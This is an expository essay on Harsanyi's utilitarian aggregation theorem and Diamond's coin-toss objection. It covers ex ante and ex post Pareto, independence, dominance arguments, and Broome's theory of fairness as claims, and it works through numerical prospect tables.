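# Ex ante and ex post Pareto, and Diamond's fairness objection to utilitarian aggregation

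## Prospects, the two Pareto principles and Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarian aggregation ranks situations by how good they are for a group. It assigns a number to how well each member fares and adds the numbers up, sometimes giving some members' numbers more weight than others'. The classical utilitarians relied on this addition without defending it. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no argument for it in Bentham and barely a statement of it in Mill. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued for it from the theory of risk. He proved that if a group follows the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and goes along with its members whenever they all agree about a risky option, then it must rank options by a weighted sum of their utilities.

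The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a sum gives the same value to handing a good to one of two people outright as to tossing a fair coin for it, although only the coin gives both a chance. Economists and philosophers have argued ever since about whether fairness lies in people's chances, in what they get, or in both. Much of the debate depends on whether we judge *ex ante*, before anyone knows which state of the world obtains, or *ex post*, afterwards.

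### Prospects and expected utility

A prospect is a table that lists the possible states of the world, the probability of each, and every individual's utility in each state. The utilities in a single state make up a final outcome, which is what everyone gets if that state obtains. Here are three prospects for two people, A and B, when a fair coin decides the state.

| Prospect | Individual | Heads (½) | Tails (½) | Expected utility |
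|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| | B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Level | A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lopsided | A | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| | B | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An expected utility is the sum of the numbers in each state, each multiplied by that state's probability. For A in the toss-up, this is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The utilities come from comparisons among risks. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate the method with fruit. If bananas are best for someone and coconuts worst, we can assign them utilities of 1 and 0. A strawberry that is exactly as good for that person as a 70 per cent chance of a banana and a 30 per cent chance of a coconut then has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, since multiplying all of A's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves A's rankings unchanged. Because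 A's and B's scales are constructed separately, nothing so far implies that A is better off at 7 than B is at 4. The table assumes a common scale, which must be supplied separately.

Harsanyi wrote about what individuals prefer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, like Greaves, write about what is better *for* each individual and what is better overall. The mathematics is the same on either reading.

A ranking yields numbers of this kind if it satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Three of them are fairly uncontroversial: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other; the ranking contains no cycles; and no prospect is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. The fourth, *independence*, causes trouble later. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities (every prospect contains one). Under independence, mixing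 two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. So if X is better than Y, a coin toss between X and Z is better than a coin toss between Y and Z, whatever Z is. The usual argument is that the two tosses end alike if the coin picks Z, and otherwise the toss with X ends better. If X and Y are equally good, replacing one with the other inside a larger lottery makes no difference to how good that lottery is. Harsanyi regarded the corresponding postulate in his own list as the decisive one, because without it the numbers would represent only the order of the prospects.

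Two weaker conditions will also matter. *Statewise dominance* is the condition that one prospect is better than another if it has the better outcome in every state. People who reject independence often keep this condition, and it is hard to see why anybody would want to drop it. *Anonymity* is the condition that swapping who gets which utility leaves an outcome equally good. In the toss-up, heads gives A 10 and B nothing, and tails gives B 10 and A nothing, so by anonymity the two outcomes are equally good. Harsanyi's theorem does not assume anonymity, which makes no sense without the common scale.

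### The two Pareto principles

Both Pareto principles, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, require the group to follow its members when they are unanimous. They differ in what the members must be unanimous about.

- *Ex ante Pareto*: if every individual has higher expected utility in one prospect than in another, the first is better for the group.
- *Ex post Pareto*: if every individual is better off in one final outcome than in another, the first outcome is better for the group.

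The lopsided prospect gives A 7 and B 4 on both heads and tails, while the level prospect gives each of them 3. Ex post Pareto therefore ranks the lopsided outcome higher in each state, and by statewise dominance the lopsided prospect is better. Ex ante Pareto ranks the prospects the same way without needing statewise dominance.

Each person has an expected utility of 5 in the toss-up and 3 in level, so both prefer the toss-up beforehand, even though they know that one of them will end up with nothing. The toss-up is therefore better by ex ante Pareto. Ex post Pareto does not rank the two prospects, because on heads A does better in the toss-up than in level and B does worse, and on tails the reverse is true.

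Neither principle ranks the toss-up against lopsided. A expects 2 more from lopsided and B expects 1 less, so ranking the two prospects requires weighing A's gain against B's loss, and unanimity provides no way to do that.

Ex ante Pareto is the more demanding principle. Mongin and Pivato point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that a final outcome can be treated as a prospect with the same entries in every state, so anyone who accepts ex ante Pareto for all prospects must also accept ex post Pareto. The toss-up and level show that the reverse does not hold.

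### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem needs ex ante Pareto in a slightly fuller form, which has two parts. By *Pareto indifference*, if two prospects have the same expected utility for each individual, they are equally good for the group. By *strict Pareto*, if a prospect is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better for the group. Assume also that each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, that the group's ranking does too, and that everyone works with the same probabilities (the result fails when beliefs differ). Write U₁, …, Uₙ for the individuals' expected utilities and W for the group's. Then there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

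W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The constant does not affect any ranking, so the group ranks prospects by the weighted sum. Two people are enough to see why.

By Pareto indifference, if lotteries p and q give A the same expected utility, and B the same expected utility, then W(p) = W(q). So how good p is for the group depends only on U_A(p) and U_B(p), and it is already irrelevant whether A's luck goes together with B's or against it. This means that W(p) = F(U_A(p), U_B(p)) for some function F, though at this point F could have any shape.

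If a new lottery gives p with probability t and q with probability 1 − t, A's expected utility in the mixture is tU_A(p) + (1 − t)U_A(q), and B's is calculated the same way. Because the group also satisfies expected utility theory, its value for the mixture is tW(p) + (1 − t)W(q). Hence if a pair of utilities lies some fraction of the way between two other pairs, F's value there lies the same fraction of the way between its values at those two pairs. A function with this property everywhere is *affine*, which means that it has the form F(x, y) = a₁x + a₂y + b.

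The signs of the weights are still open, and strict Pareto fixes them. If two lotteries p and q are equally good for B but p is better for A, the group must rank p higher. Since W(p) − W(q) = a₁(U_A(p) − U_A(q)), a₁ is positive. The same reasoning applies to B. Harsanyi remarked in a note that ruling out negative weights takes one more postulate. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya 2023) gives a full proof for any number of people and covers a case that this sketch skips. If people's utilities move together, there may be no two lotteries that differ in value for only one person. The weights are then not unique, but one can still choose positive ones.

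Gustafsson and Kowalczyk have a more concrete route to the same place. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and neither has any use for a coconut. Consider two coin tosses:

- heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry; tails, both get coconuts;
- heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut; tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Each person faces the same chances in both tosses, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good. If the group values two coconuts at 0, expected utility implies that half the value of (apple, strawberry) equals half the value of (apple, coconut) plus half the value of (coconut, strawberry). Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving both people their fruit is the value of giving only Ann hers plus the value of giving only Bob his, which is where the addition in utilitarianism comes from.

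Someone who cares about equality of outcomes ought to object to the first step, because ex ante Pareto gives no weight to whether Ann and Bob end up equally well off. In one toss, they both do well or both do badly; in the other, one of them is certain to get a coconut while the other eats fruit they like.

The result is fairly robust. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto condition still leave the group with a rule close to a weighted sum. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, extend the theorem to people who sometimes cannot say which of two lotteries is better, and obtain a family of weighted sums instead of a single one.

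### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem determines the form of the group's criterion but not the weights. With equal weights, the totals in the table are 10 for the toss-up, 11 for lopsided and 6 for level. If B counts three times as much as A, they are 20, 19 and 12, so the toss-up now ranks above lopsided. The toss-up beats level on any positive weights. A weight does not measure a person's importance by itself, because if every number on B's scale is doubled, B's weight has to be halved to keep the same ranking. The weights can even be absorbed into the scales to give an unweighted sum, as *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) notes, but this only changes the notation. To say that two people count equally, one must first say when a gain to one is as large as a gain to the other, and A's and B's separate rankings contain no information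 about that.

Mongin and Pivato regret that Harsanyi later chose the utility scales to make the weights equal, since no premise of the theorem supports that choice. In 1955 he had been more careful, and allowed that different observers might give the same people different weights. He also had a separate argument for equal weights, in which an impartial observer ranks societies as if he had the same chance of being each person in them. Applied economists often skip the problem and average people's utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes clear that the theorem does not justify this unless the scales already mean something.

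One way to fix the weights is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, and then add. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive this method from anonymity, strict Pareto and expected utility, together with conditions on which other options may influence the ranking. An example they take from Pearce shows how much the result depends on the range of options. Under one policy, each of four children has 1,001 toys and a fifth child dies of an illness. Under the other, the four have 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only these two options set the scales, each extra toy counts for 1, as does the fifth child's life, so the first policy scores 4 and the second scores 1. If there are also options under which each of the four would die instead, the extra toy is worth almost nothing on their scales,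 and the second policy scores much higher than the first. Harsanyi's premises are consistent with both calculations, since both are weighted sums.

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, raised a different objection, that utilitarians add up welfare and nobody had shown that Harsanyi's utilities measure it. As Greaves explains, the utilities might put outcomes in the right order for each person but still get the *ratios of differences* between them wrong. If A is indifferent between a middling outcome and a coin toss between the best and the worst, the middling outcome's utility is halfway up the scale. But A may be indifferent only because A dislikes risk, and the outcome may be much less than halfway up in welfare. The group's good would then be a sum of some curved function of welfare, which is what prioritarians (who give extra weight to gains for the worse off) believe and utilitarians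 deny. Harsanyi saw no point in using these utilities to settle policy while refusing to call them welfare, and dismissed the idea as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends him with a better argument than his own. She argues that before decision theory, several scales fitted the use of the word "well-being" and nothing singled out one of them, so there was no definite quantity for Harsanyi to have missed, and he was free to make the word precise. Mongin and Pivato are less generous to Harsanyi but still think the critics overreached, because showing that the utilities *might* fail to measure welfare does not show that they do fail, and further axioms could close the gap. The additive formula holds whether or not the utilities measure welfare.

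### The dilemma for egalitarians

Egalitarians can accept Harsanyi's theorem if they object only to inequality of income, or of welfare on some other scale, since they can say that the utilities in the theorem already allow for it. A weighted sum of utilities can favour an equal division of money if an extra pound adds less utility to the rich than to the poor. But someone who is averse to inequality in these utilities themselves wants a nonlinear rule, and so must reject at least one of the theorem's premises. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's account of the objections, one camp denies ex ante Pareto for risky prospects but keeps it for certain outcomes, and another denies the axioms of expected utility, especially independence.

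A simple inequality-averse formula ranks final outcomes by the sum of the square roots of the two utilities. The toss-up scores √10 + √0, about 3.16, whichever way the coin lands, and level scores √3 + √3, about 3.46. Averaging over the two states changes neither figure, so level is better. A group that reasons like this satisfies expected utility theory and ex post Pareto, but it rejects a prospect that both members prefer, since each has an expected utility of 5 from the toss-up and 3 from level. Some will find this acceptable. Hosoya has an independent reason for thinking that the Pareto condition is too strong. Under Pareto indifference, a group must treat a risk that falls on one person exactly as that person would, so it can never be more cautious on people's behalf than they are for themselves, although caution is arguably what one wants from somebody who acts for others.

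We can instead apply the same formula to the expected utilities. The toss-up now scores √5 + √5, about 4.47, level stays at 3.46, and the group agrees with its members. But this ranking violates independence, which requires a coin toss between two equally good options to be exactly as good as either of them. Giving 10 to A for certain and giving 10 to B for certain each score 3.16, while the coin toss between them scores 4.47. Diamond's case has the same structure, and he took it as a reason not to hold the group to expected utility theory.

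## Diamond's objection and Harsanyi's replies

The objection comes from Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a two-page comment on Harsanyi's article. A government has one indivisible good to give to one of two people, A and B, who are alike in every way that matters. It can give the good to A, or it can toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Whoever gets the good has a utility of 1, and the other has a utility of 0.

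| Prospect | Individual | Heads (½) | Tails (½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | A | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| | B | 0 | 1 | ½ |

With a weight of 1 on each person, the weighted sum is 1 + 0 = 1 for the outright prospect and ½ + ½ = 1 for the coin prospect, so the two are equally good by Harsanyi's criterion. Diamond thought the coin prospect strictly better, because it gives B a "fair shake" and the outright prospect does not.

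Robert Strotz published an earlier version of Diamond's objection in 1958, in an article on the just distribution of income, and he argued about it with Franklin Fisher and Jerome Rothenberg in the early 1960s.

Many institutions act on the same intuition. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, mention military drafts, kidney machines, school places and public housing among the things that societies allot by lottery. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe a the case of a seaman called Holmes. After a ship sank in 1841, he helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat without anyone drawing lots. The judge at his trial held that only a draw would have put people with equal rights on an equal footing. The judge also thought that lots guard against partiality and oppression. A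 utilitarian can accept this second reason, because the harm that corrupt officials do lowers people's utilities. But in Diamond's example the utilities already include every effect of that kind, and the coin still seems better.

Making the weights slightly unequal breaks the tie but does not remove the problem. Suppose A's weight is 0.51 and B's is 0.49. Giving the good to A outright now scores 0.51, and the coin prospect scores 0.51 × ½ + 0.49 × ½ = 0.5, so the group strictly prefers to give B no chance. If we exchange the weights, the coin beats giving the good to A, but giving it to B outright beats the coin. The coin's score is always the average of the scores for the two outright gifts, so it can never exceed both. Anyone who shares Diamond's intuition will probably find the strict preference worse than the tie, because a difference of 0.02 in the weights is enough to override B's claim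 to a chance.

### Which premise the objection attacks

Laid out in full, the argument has three premises that cannot all be true.

1. Giving the good to A for certain and giving it to B for certain are equally good.
2. If two options are equally good, a coin toss between them is exactly as good as either.
3. The coin prospect is better than the outright prospect.

The first premise is an instance of anonymity, and the second follows from independence. Together they imply that the coin prospect is exactly as good as the outright prospect, which contradicts the third premise.

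Diamond kept anonymity and his verdict about the coin, and gave up independence for group choices, though he was willing to accept it for individual ones. He thought that a person choosing for herself can reasonably care only about the final outcome, while a society also has an interest in how it makes the choice.

Ex ante Pareto plays no part in this argument. A expects 1 from the outright prospect and ½ from the coin, while B expects 0 and ½, so there is no unanimous preference for the group to respect. Harsanyi wrote in 1975 that egalitarians who found the weighted sum not egalitarian enough should reject his Pareto condition and leave the axioms of rational choice alone. That advice may suit people who dislike unequal outcomes, but it does not address Diamond's objection, because a group that dropped the Pareto condition and kept independence and anonymity would still be indifferent between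 the outright prospect and the coin.

Diamond's complaint also differs from the complaint that utilitarians ignore unequal outcomes. Under either prospect, one person ends up with 1 and the other with 0, so the final inequality is the same. Suppose instead that the good were divisible and that A and B could each have a utility of ½ for certain. Someone who objects only to unequal outcomes ranks this equal split above both of Diamond's prospects and has no reason to prefer one of those prospects to the other. Someone who cares only about equal chances ranks the equal split and the coin equally, since each person expects ½ either way, and ranks both above the outright prospect.

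Mongin and Pivato treat Diamond's example as extending older egalitarian criticisms of utilitarianism to risk. They add that it also challenged the egalitarians, whose doctrine concerned the distribution of riskless benefits and who now had to decide how it applied to chances.

### Dominance and anonymity already force the tie

Giving up independence is not enough to allow Diamond's verdict. On heads, both prospects give the good to A, so their outcomes are identical. On tails, the outright prospect gives it to A and the coin prospect gives it to B, and these outcomes are equally good by anonymity. The two prospects therefore have equally good outcomes in every state, and it is hard to see how the coin prospect could be better overall.

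Some versions of statewise dominance cover ties, and under those the proof is already complete. The version used here applies only when one prospect has a strictly better outcome in every state, so the proof needs one more step. If we add a small amount ε to both people's utilities in the outright prospect, A gets 1 + ε and B gets ε whichever way the coin lands.

- On heads, the coin prospect gives A 1 and B 0. Both people do better under the sweetened outright prospect, so its outcome is better by ex post Pareto.
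- On tails, the coin prospect gives A 0 and B 1. By anonymity this is as good as giving A 1 and B 0, and the sweetened outcome is better than that.

By statewise dominance, the sweetened outright prospect is better than the coin prospect, however small ε is. If the coin prospect were better than the unsweetened outright prospect, a small enough sweetener would not make up the difference. Every sweetener does, so the coin prospect is not better. The same argument with the sweetener added to the coin prospect shows that the outright prospect is not better either. The only extra assumption is continuity, meaning that a small enough improvement cannot outweigh a real difference. Even without continuity, the fairness of the toss could never outweigh the smallest benefit to A and B.

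The proof does not use independence or weighted sums. Diamond's example is therefore a problem for any criterion that ranks final outcomes impartially and respects dominance, including many that egalitarians like. Every outcome in the table scores √1 + √0 = 1 if we add the square roots of the utilities, and 0 if we look only at the worse-off person. Neither criterion gives any reason to toss the coin. Making the group averse to risk does not help, because the outcome has the same value for the group whether the coin lands heads or tails.

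A group that applies the square roots to expected utilities instead does share Diamond's preference, since the coin prospect scores about 1.41 and the outright prospect 1. But a certain 1.1 for A and 0.1 for B scores only about 1.37, so the group would also prefer the coin toss to that. It would know before the toss that it will regret this choice however the coin lands. If the coin lands heads, A and B are both worse off than under the certain option. If it lands tails, B has 1 and A has 0, whereas the certain option would have given the better-off person 1.1 and the worse-off person 0.1.

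Defenders of Diamond can accept this drawback. They can also deny that the table describes the outcomes fully, as the philosopher John Broome does when he counts unfair treatment as a harm to B that is part of the outcome. But they cannot present the objection as one to independence alone, because it also applies to statewise dominance.

### Rationality in public and in private

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces this line of criticism from Diamond through a 1970 book by Sen to Harsanyi's 1975 reply. There Harsanyi denied that welfare economists have a special exemption from Bayesian rationality, which here means the axioms of expected utility theory. Diamond and Sen were prepared to accept the axioms for a person's own decisions, and Harsanyi replied that public decisions need at least as much rationality as private ones. We judge a trustee who gambles foolishly with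 a client's savings more harshly than a man who does so with his own. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, still held that the axioms are inescapable for anyone who makes policy.

Sen answered that Harsanyi's reply begs the question, because it assumes that independence is a requirement of rationality for a chooser who has to be fair to several people, and that was the point in dispute. Once a coin has come up heads, someone choosing among prizes for herself can ignore what would have happened on tails. It is less plausible that a government can ignore this if B would have received something only on tails.

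John Rawls had a similar complaint about utilitarianism in general. In a passage quoted in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, he says that utilitarians apply "the principle of rational choice for one man" to society, as if benefits to different people were like benefits at different stages of one life.

The contrast between choosing for oneself and choosing among people with competing claims is better than the one between private and public decisions. In a well-known example of the economist Mark Machina's, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her children gets a treat. Her decision is private, but fairness seems to matter there too. Diamond's position can therefore hold officials to the same standard of rationality as private individuals, but it requires a different account of what a chooser may care about when several people want the same thing.

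Sen's charge is fair, but it does not establish that Diamond was right, because an axiom can lack support without being false. Harsanyi could also have made a better reply with the dominance argument, which needs no analogy between governments and individuals. It starts from impartiality about outcomes, which Diamond accepts, and the principle that a government should not choose a prospect that turns out worse whatever happens. Anyone who rejects the argument has to explain why the way B lost should matter once B has lost, and Diamond only asserts in his comment that it does. In *Non-Linear Social Welfare Functions* (1977), Sen called Harsanyi's critique interesting and important, and explained again why he rejected it.

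### The lottery of life

In his other reply, Harsanyi doubted that lotteries make anything fairer, but argued that even if they did, the government would not need to hold one, because accidents of birth and personal history have already distributed advantages at random. He asked why a lottery run by bureaucrats should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If luck made A the sort of person who gets the good, then B has already had a chance at it.

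In one of his examples, Harsanyi imagined that genetic engineers could take everyone's genetic endowments and redistribute them at random. Few people think this would be fairer than leaving things alone, and Harsanyi took this to show that we do not value randomization for its own sake.

Epstein and Segal share Harsanyi's reaction to the genetic reshuffle but reject the conclusion he draws from it. They suggest that, from a standpoint before birth, we can think of people as having names but no genes yet. Everyone wants the best endowment and nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else, so a random allocation is best. Nature then carries one out. Afterwards, people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, and a second draw would add nothing. A believer in fair chances should therefore expect the reaction that Harsanyi relied on. Epstein and Segal also repeat Sen's remark that a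 utilitarian has no objection to the reshuffle, because it leaves the same endowments and changes only their owners. On this view, if the reshuffle strikes us as *wrong*, and not merely pointless, the example counts against Harsanyi.

They make the same point with a case in which swapping organs between people is free and entirely safe. When somebody's kidney fails, society can either leave things as they are or pick another person at random and force the two to exchange kidneys. Either way, one person has a failed kidney and the other a healthy one, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Most of us would think the forced exchange much worse. Epstein and Segal can agree, because on their view the original misfortune was already a random draw, and the healthy person now has a better claim to the healthy kidney.

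So far this defends lotteries without showing that B deserves one. Epstein and Segal agree with Harsanyi that a natural lottery is as good as an artificial one, and disagree only in thinking that there ought to be some lottery. This matters in a third case of theirs, in which a country has to send one of two people to war, identical except that one has green eyes and the other blue. A rule that drafts whoever has green eyes looks arbitrary, but eye colour was itself a matter of chance, and before birth the rule gave both people the same risk. Epstein and Segal say that if society is still indifferent after the births about which of them to draft, it should hold a lottery. If it regards the births as the lottery, it will no longer be indifferent and should apply the rule. Their axioms do not determine which attitude to take, because they do not fix the moment from which people's chances start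 to count. Harsanyi had asked why those chances should not start to count before birth.

One reason to doubt Harsanyi's starting point is that it would excuse almost anything. An official who gives every kidney to his cousins could point out that anybody might have been born his cousin. If the lottery of birth makes the outright gift to A fair, it makes this fair too. Harsanyi could accept that, since he would object to the official only if the kidneys did less good than they might have done. But his reply is meant to satisfy people who think that chances matter, and they will not want an argument that excuses every kind of favouritism.

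### Lotteries over identities and over outcomes

Grant and colleagues question the assumption that the natural lottery and the government's lottery are interchangeable. They return to Harsanyi's impartial observer, who faces two kinds of risk. The *identity lottery* determines who she is and exists only in her imagination. The *outcome lottery* determines what happens in society, and its members really face it. Grant and colleagues call the first risk "accidents of birth" and the second "life chances".

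Suppose that the observer has an equal chance of being A or B. The government's options then look like this to her:

- In the outright prospect, she gets the good if she turns out to be A, so her chance is ½.
- In the coin prospect, she has a ¼ chance of being A and winning and a ¼ chance of being B and winning, which again makes ½.

Harsanyi's observer looks only at the total, so she is indifferent between risk about who she will be and risk about what will happen to that person. This indifference follows from Harsanyi's independence axiom, which he applies to the observer for every kind of mixture, including mixtures that change identities and outcomes together. He never states the indifference as a separate assumption.

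Grant and colleagues apply independence more narrowly, and require three things. If the observer knows that she will be a particular person, she ranks outcome lotteries as that person does. Each individual satisfies independence for outcome lotteries, which are the ones that individuals face. The observer satisfies independence for identity lotteries, which are the ones that she faces. They also assume continuity, and that no outcome lottery under consideration is worse than another for everybody. Write z_A and z_B for the observer's chances of being A and B, and ℓ for the outcome lottery. Harsanyi's formula for the value of her situation is

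V(z, ℓ) = z_A U_A(ℓ) + z_B U_B(ℓ),

and the weaker axioms lead to

V(z, ℓ) = z_A φ_A(U_A(ℓ)) + z_B φ_B(U_B(ℓ)),

where φ_A and φ_B are continuous increasing functions that may be curved. The observer first works out each person's expected utility, then transforms it, and only then averages over the people she might be.

If both functions are square roots and the identities are equally likely, the outright prospect is worth ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5 to her and the coin prospect is worth ½√½ + ½√½, about 0.71, so she prefers the coin. In general, Grant and colleagues prove that the functions are concave (each further gain counts for less, as with the square root) exactly when the observer would rather face a given risk as a life chance than as an accident of birth. If she is indifferent between the two kinds of risk, the functions are straight lines and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

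With separate functions for A and B, the observer can also take account of how each person feels about risk. Suppose that φ_A is the square root and φ_B leaves utilities unchanged. She is indifferent between being A with the good and being B with it, and between being A without it and being B without it. But facing the coin toss as A is worth √½, about 0.71, and facing it as B is worth 0.5, so she would rather face it as A. If we require her to be indifferent about which of them faces such a risk, the two functions must be the same. That shared function can still be concave, so the requirement is compatible with a concern for fairness.

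This is a better answer to the lottery of life than an appeal to intuition about coins, because it identifies the assumption that Harsanyi needs. It also weakens his charge of irrationality, since everybody in the model satisfies independence for the lotteries they face. It does not prove that life chances matter more than accidents of birth. The obvious further reason to think so is that nobody ever took part in the identity lottery. B did not exist before birth with a chance of getting A's position, but B does exist when the government tosses a coin, and might get the good. Mongin and Pivato have a related doubt about the observer. If she has to ignore even her own preferences, she has arguably given up her identity, and it becomes unclear who is doing the ranking.

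The formula is still open to the dominance argument. With the square roots and equal chances of being either person, the observer values a certain 1.1 for A and 0.1 for B at about 0.68, and the coin at 0.71. She therefore prefers the coin, even though she would prefer the certain outcome to the coin's result whether it landed heads or tails.

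## Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

A defender of Harsanyi can agree with Diamond that the coin toss is better and still keep expected utility theory. Diamond's table gives B the same utility, 0, for losing a fair toss as for never getting a chance. But in the second case B goes without the good and is also treated unfairly. If the unfairness is bad for B, the table omits that harm. Let d be the size of the harm, measured on the same utility scale as the good.

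| Prospect | Individual | Heads (½) | Tails (½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | −d | −d | −d |
| Coin | A | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| | B | 0 | 1 | ½ |

With equal weights, the outright prospect now scores 1 − d and the coin prospect scores 1, so the coin prospect has the higher sum for every positive d.

Independence still holds because the coin prospect is no longer a mixture of the two outright gifts. A real mixture would be a toss to choose between two officials, one who always favours A and one who always favours B. Either official would treat someone unfairly, so this toss is worth 1 − d, the same as either outright gift.

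The dominance argument now supports the coin. On heads, A has 1 under both prospects, while B has 0 with the coin and −d without it. On tails, the coin gives one person 1 and the other 0, which is better than 1 and −d. Fairness can also outweigh other benefits. If we add ε to both people's utilities in the outright prospect, its total is 1 + 2ε − d, so the coin is still better if 2ε is less than d. The coin can also be better when the two people's utilities have slightly unequal weights. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, giving the good to A outright scores 0.51 − 0.49d, which is below the coin's 0.5 once d exceeds about 0.02.

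John Broome has given the fullest defence of this reply, although in an earlier technical note, *Equity in Risk Bearing* (Broome 1982), he found the utility functions of expected utility theory incompatible with valuing fairness.

### Broome's theory of claims

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires a random choice, and argued that utilitarianism gives an inadequate answer. He developed his own answer, based on *claims*, in his 1990 paper "Fairness" and his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. A person has a claim to a good when a reason for giving it to them is also a duty owed to them. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, gives the examples of children, who have a claim to their parents' attention, and sick people, who have a claim to see a doctor. Needing something does not always give you a claim to it. If you need an onion for dinner, you may have a claim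 on a neighbour you have helped before, but not on most other people who own onions.

In Broome's theory, fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Only the comparison between people matters, so giving a good to neither of two people with equal claims is perfectly fair. We should not throw the good away, however, because we are separately required to satisfy claims and because the good would benefit someone. Piller describes a doctor who can help either one patient or two others, all with equal claims. The doctor could be perfectly fair only by helping nobody, but should obviously help somebody. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, takes a similar view of a choice between saving five people and saving one. He thinks that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that you should save the five without tossing one, because the greater good overrides fairness.

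When two people have equal claims to something indivisible, giving it to either one leaves the other's claim unsatisfied. A lottery at least gives both the same chance of getting it. If one claim is twice as strong as the other, the stronger claimant should get a two-thirds chance. It is hard to see how anyone could measure claims precisely enough to set such odds, but Diamond's example avoids this problem because A and B have equal claims.

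A lottery is only a partial substitute, which the table above does not reflect. The loser of a fair toss goes without the good while someone with an equal claim gets it, so on Broome's theory the loser also suffers some unfairness. If u is this smaller unfairness, the coin prospect scores 1 − u, the outright prospect 1 − d, and withholding the good 0. The coin beats the outright gift if u is less than d, and beats withholding if u is less than 1. Piller thinks that u is sometimes too large. Children who cannot agree on a Sunday outing may refuse to draw lots because they would rather stay at home than see a brother or sister win. On Broome's theory, their objection has some merit.

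### Does redescription empty the axioms of content?

If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, it seems that no ranking could violate the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose the description of each outcome includes p, A's chance of getting the good. The group can then value the prospect at 1 − c(p), where c(p) is a penalty that depends on that chance. Since c can be any function, the group could prefer a coin that lands heads 37 per cent of the time to any other coin and still satisfy the axioms. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to coconuts and coconuts to apples could likewise claim to be consistent, by insisting that getting an apple instead of a banana is a different outcome from getting an apple instead of a coconut.

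In *Weighing Goods*, Broome answers by restricting how outcomes may be described. He holds that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Unfair treatment plausibly meets this test, but the 37 per cent coin does not unless someone can explain why it matters.

Counting unfairness as part of the outcome protects the axioms from Diamond's objection, but they can no longer settle the dispute. Whether Diamond's preference violates independence now depends on whether it is reasonable to care how B came to lose, which is what Diamond and Harsanyi disagreed about. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, but he cannot use it against anyone who thinks B has a legitimate complaint.

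The axioms still have consequences once we have settled the list of outcomes. Suppose an official is equally likely to toss a fair coin for the good or to give it to A outright. If losing a fair toss does B no extra harm, the group must value this arrangement at 1 − d/2, halfway between the coin toss and the outright gift. Someone might object that B had a quarter chance all along, and so suffers a moderate unfairness whichever the official does. This would draw a further distinction between outcomes, which would need its own justification.

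### Outcomes that no one could be certain of

Another difficulty arises because we construct utilities by comparing getting one outcome for certain with a lottery over others. To do this for "A gets the good after a fair toss against B", we need a prospect in which this outcome is certain. But if A is certain to get the good, the toss does not seem fair. The usual proofs of Harsanyi's theorem have the same problem, because they assume that we can mix outcomes in any proportions.

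One answer is that the toss may already be over. If the official tossed a fair coin yesterday and A won, it is certain today that A gets the good after a fair toss. The description refers to the chance B had at the time, so it can be true even if B's chance today is zero. This shows that the outcome can be certain, but it does not make every mixture available to someone who has yet to decide whether to toss a coin. It is also doubtful that people have definite preferences about combinations they could never face.

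A more thorough answer is to use the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which attaches values to propositions and doesn't need to assume that every outcome can occur in every state. Broome proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem within that theory in 1990. The difficulty is therefore more a problem for the standard proofs than for the idea that unfairness is part of what happens to B.

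### Is unfairness bad for anyone?

If B never learns that the official gave the good straight to A, and does not care about fairness, it is less obvious that B is worse off by d. Broome replies that a claim is a duty owed to B in particular, so B is the one who suffers if the official neglects it. But we can wrong people without making their lives go worse. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend, though arguably without reducing the friend's welfare. So even if the official wrongs B by neglecting a duty owed to B, it does not follow that B has a lower utility.

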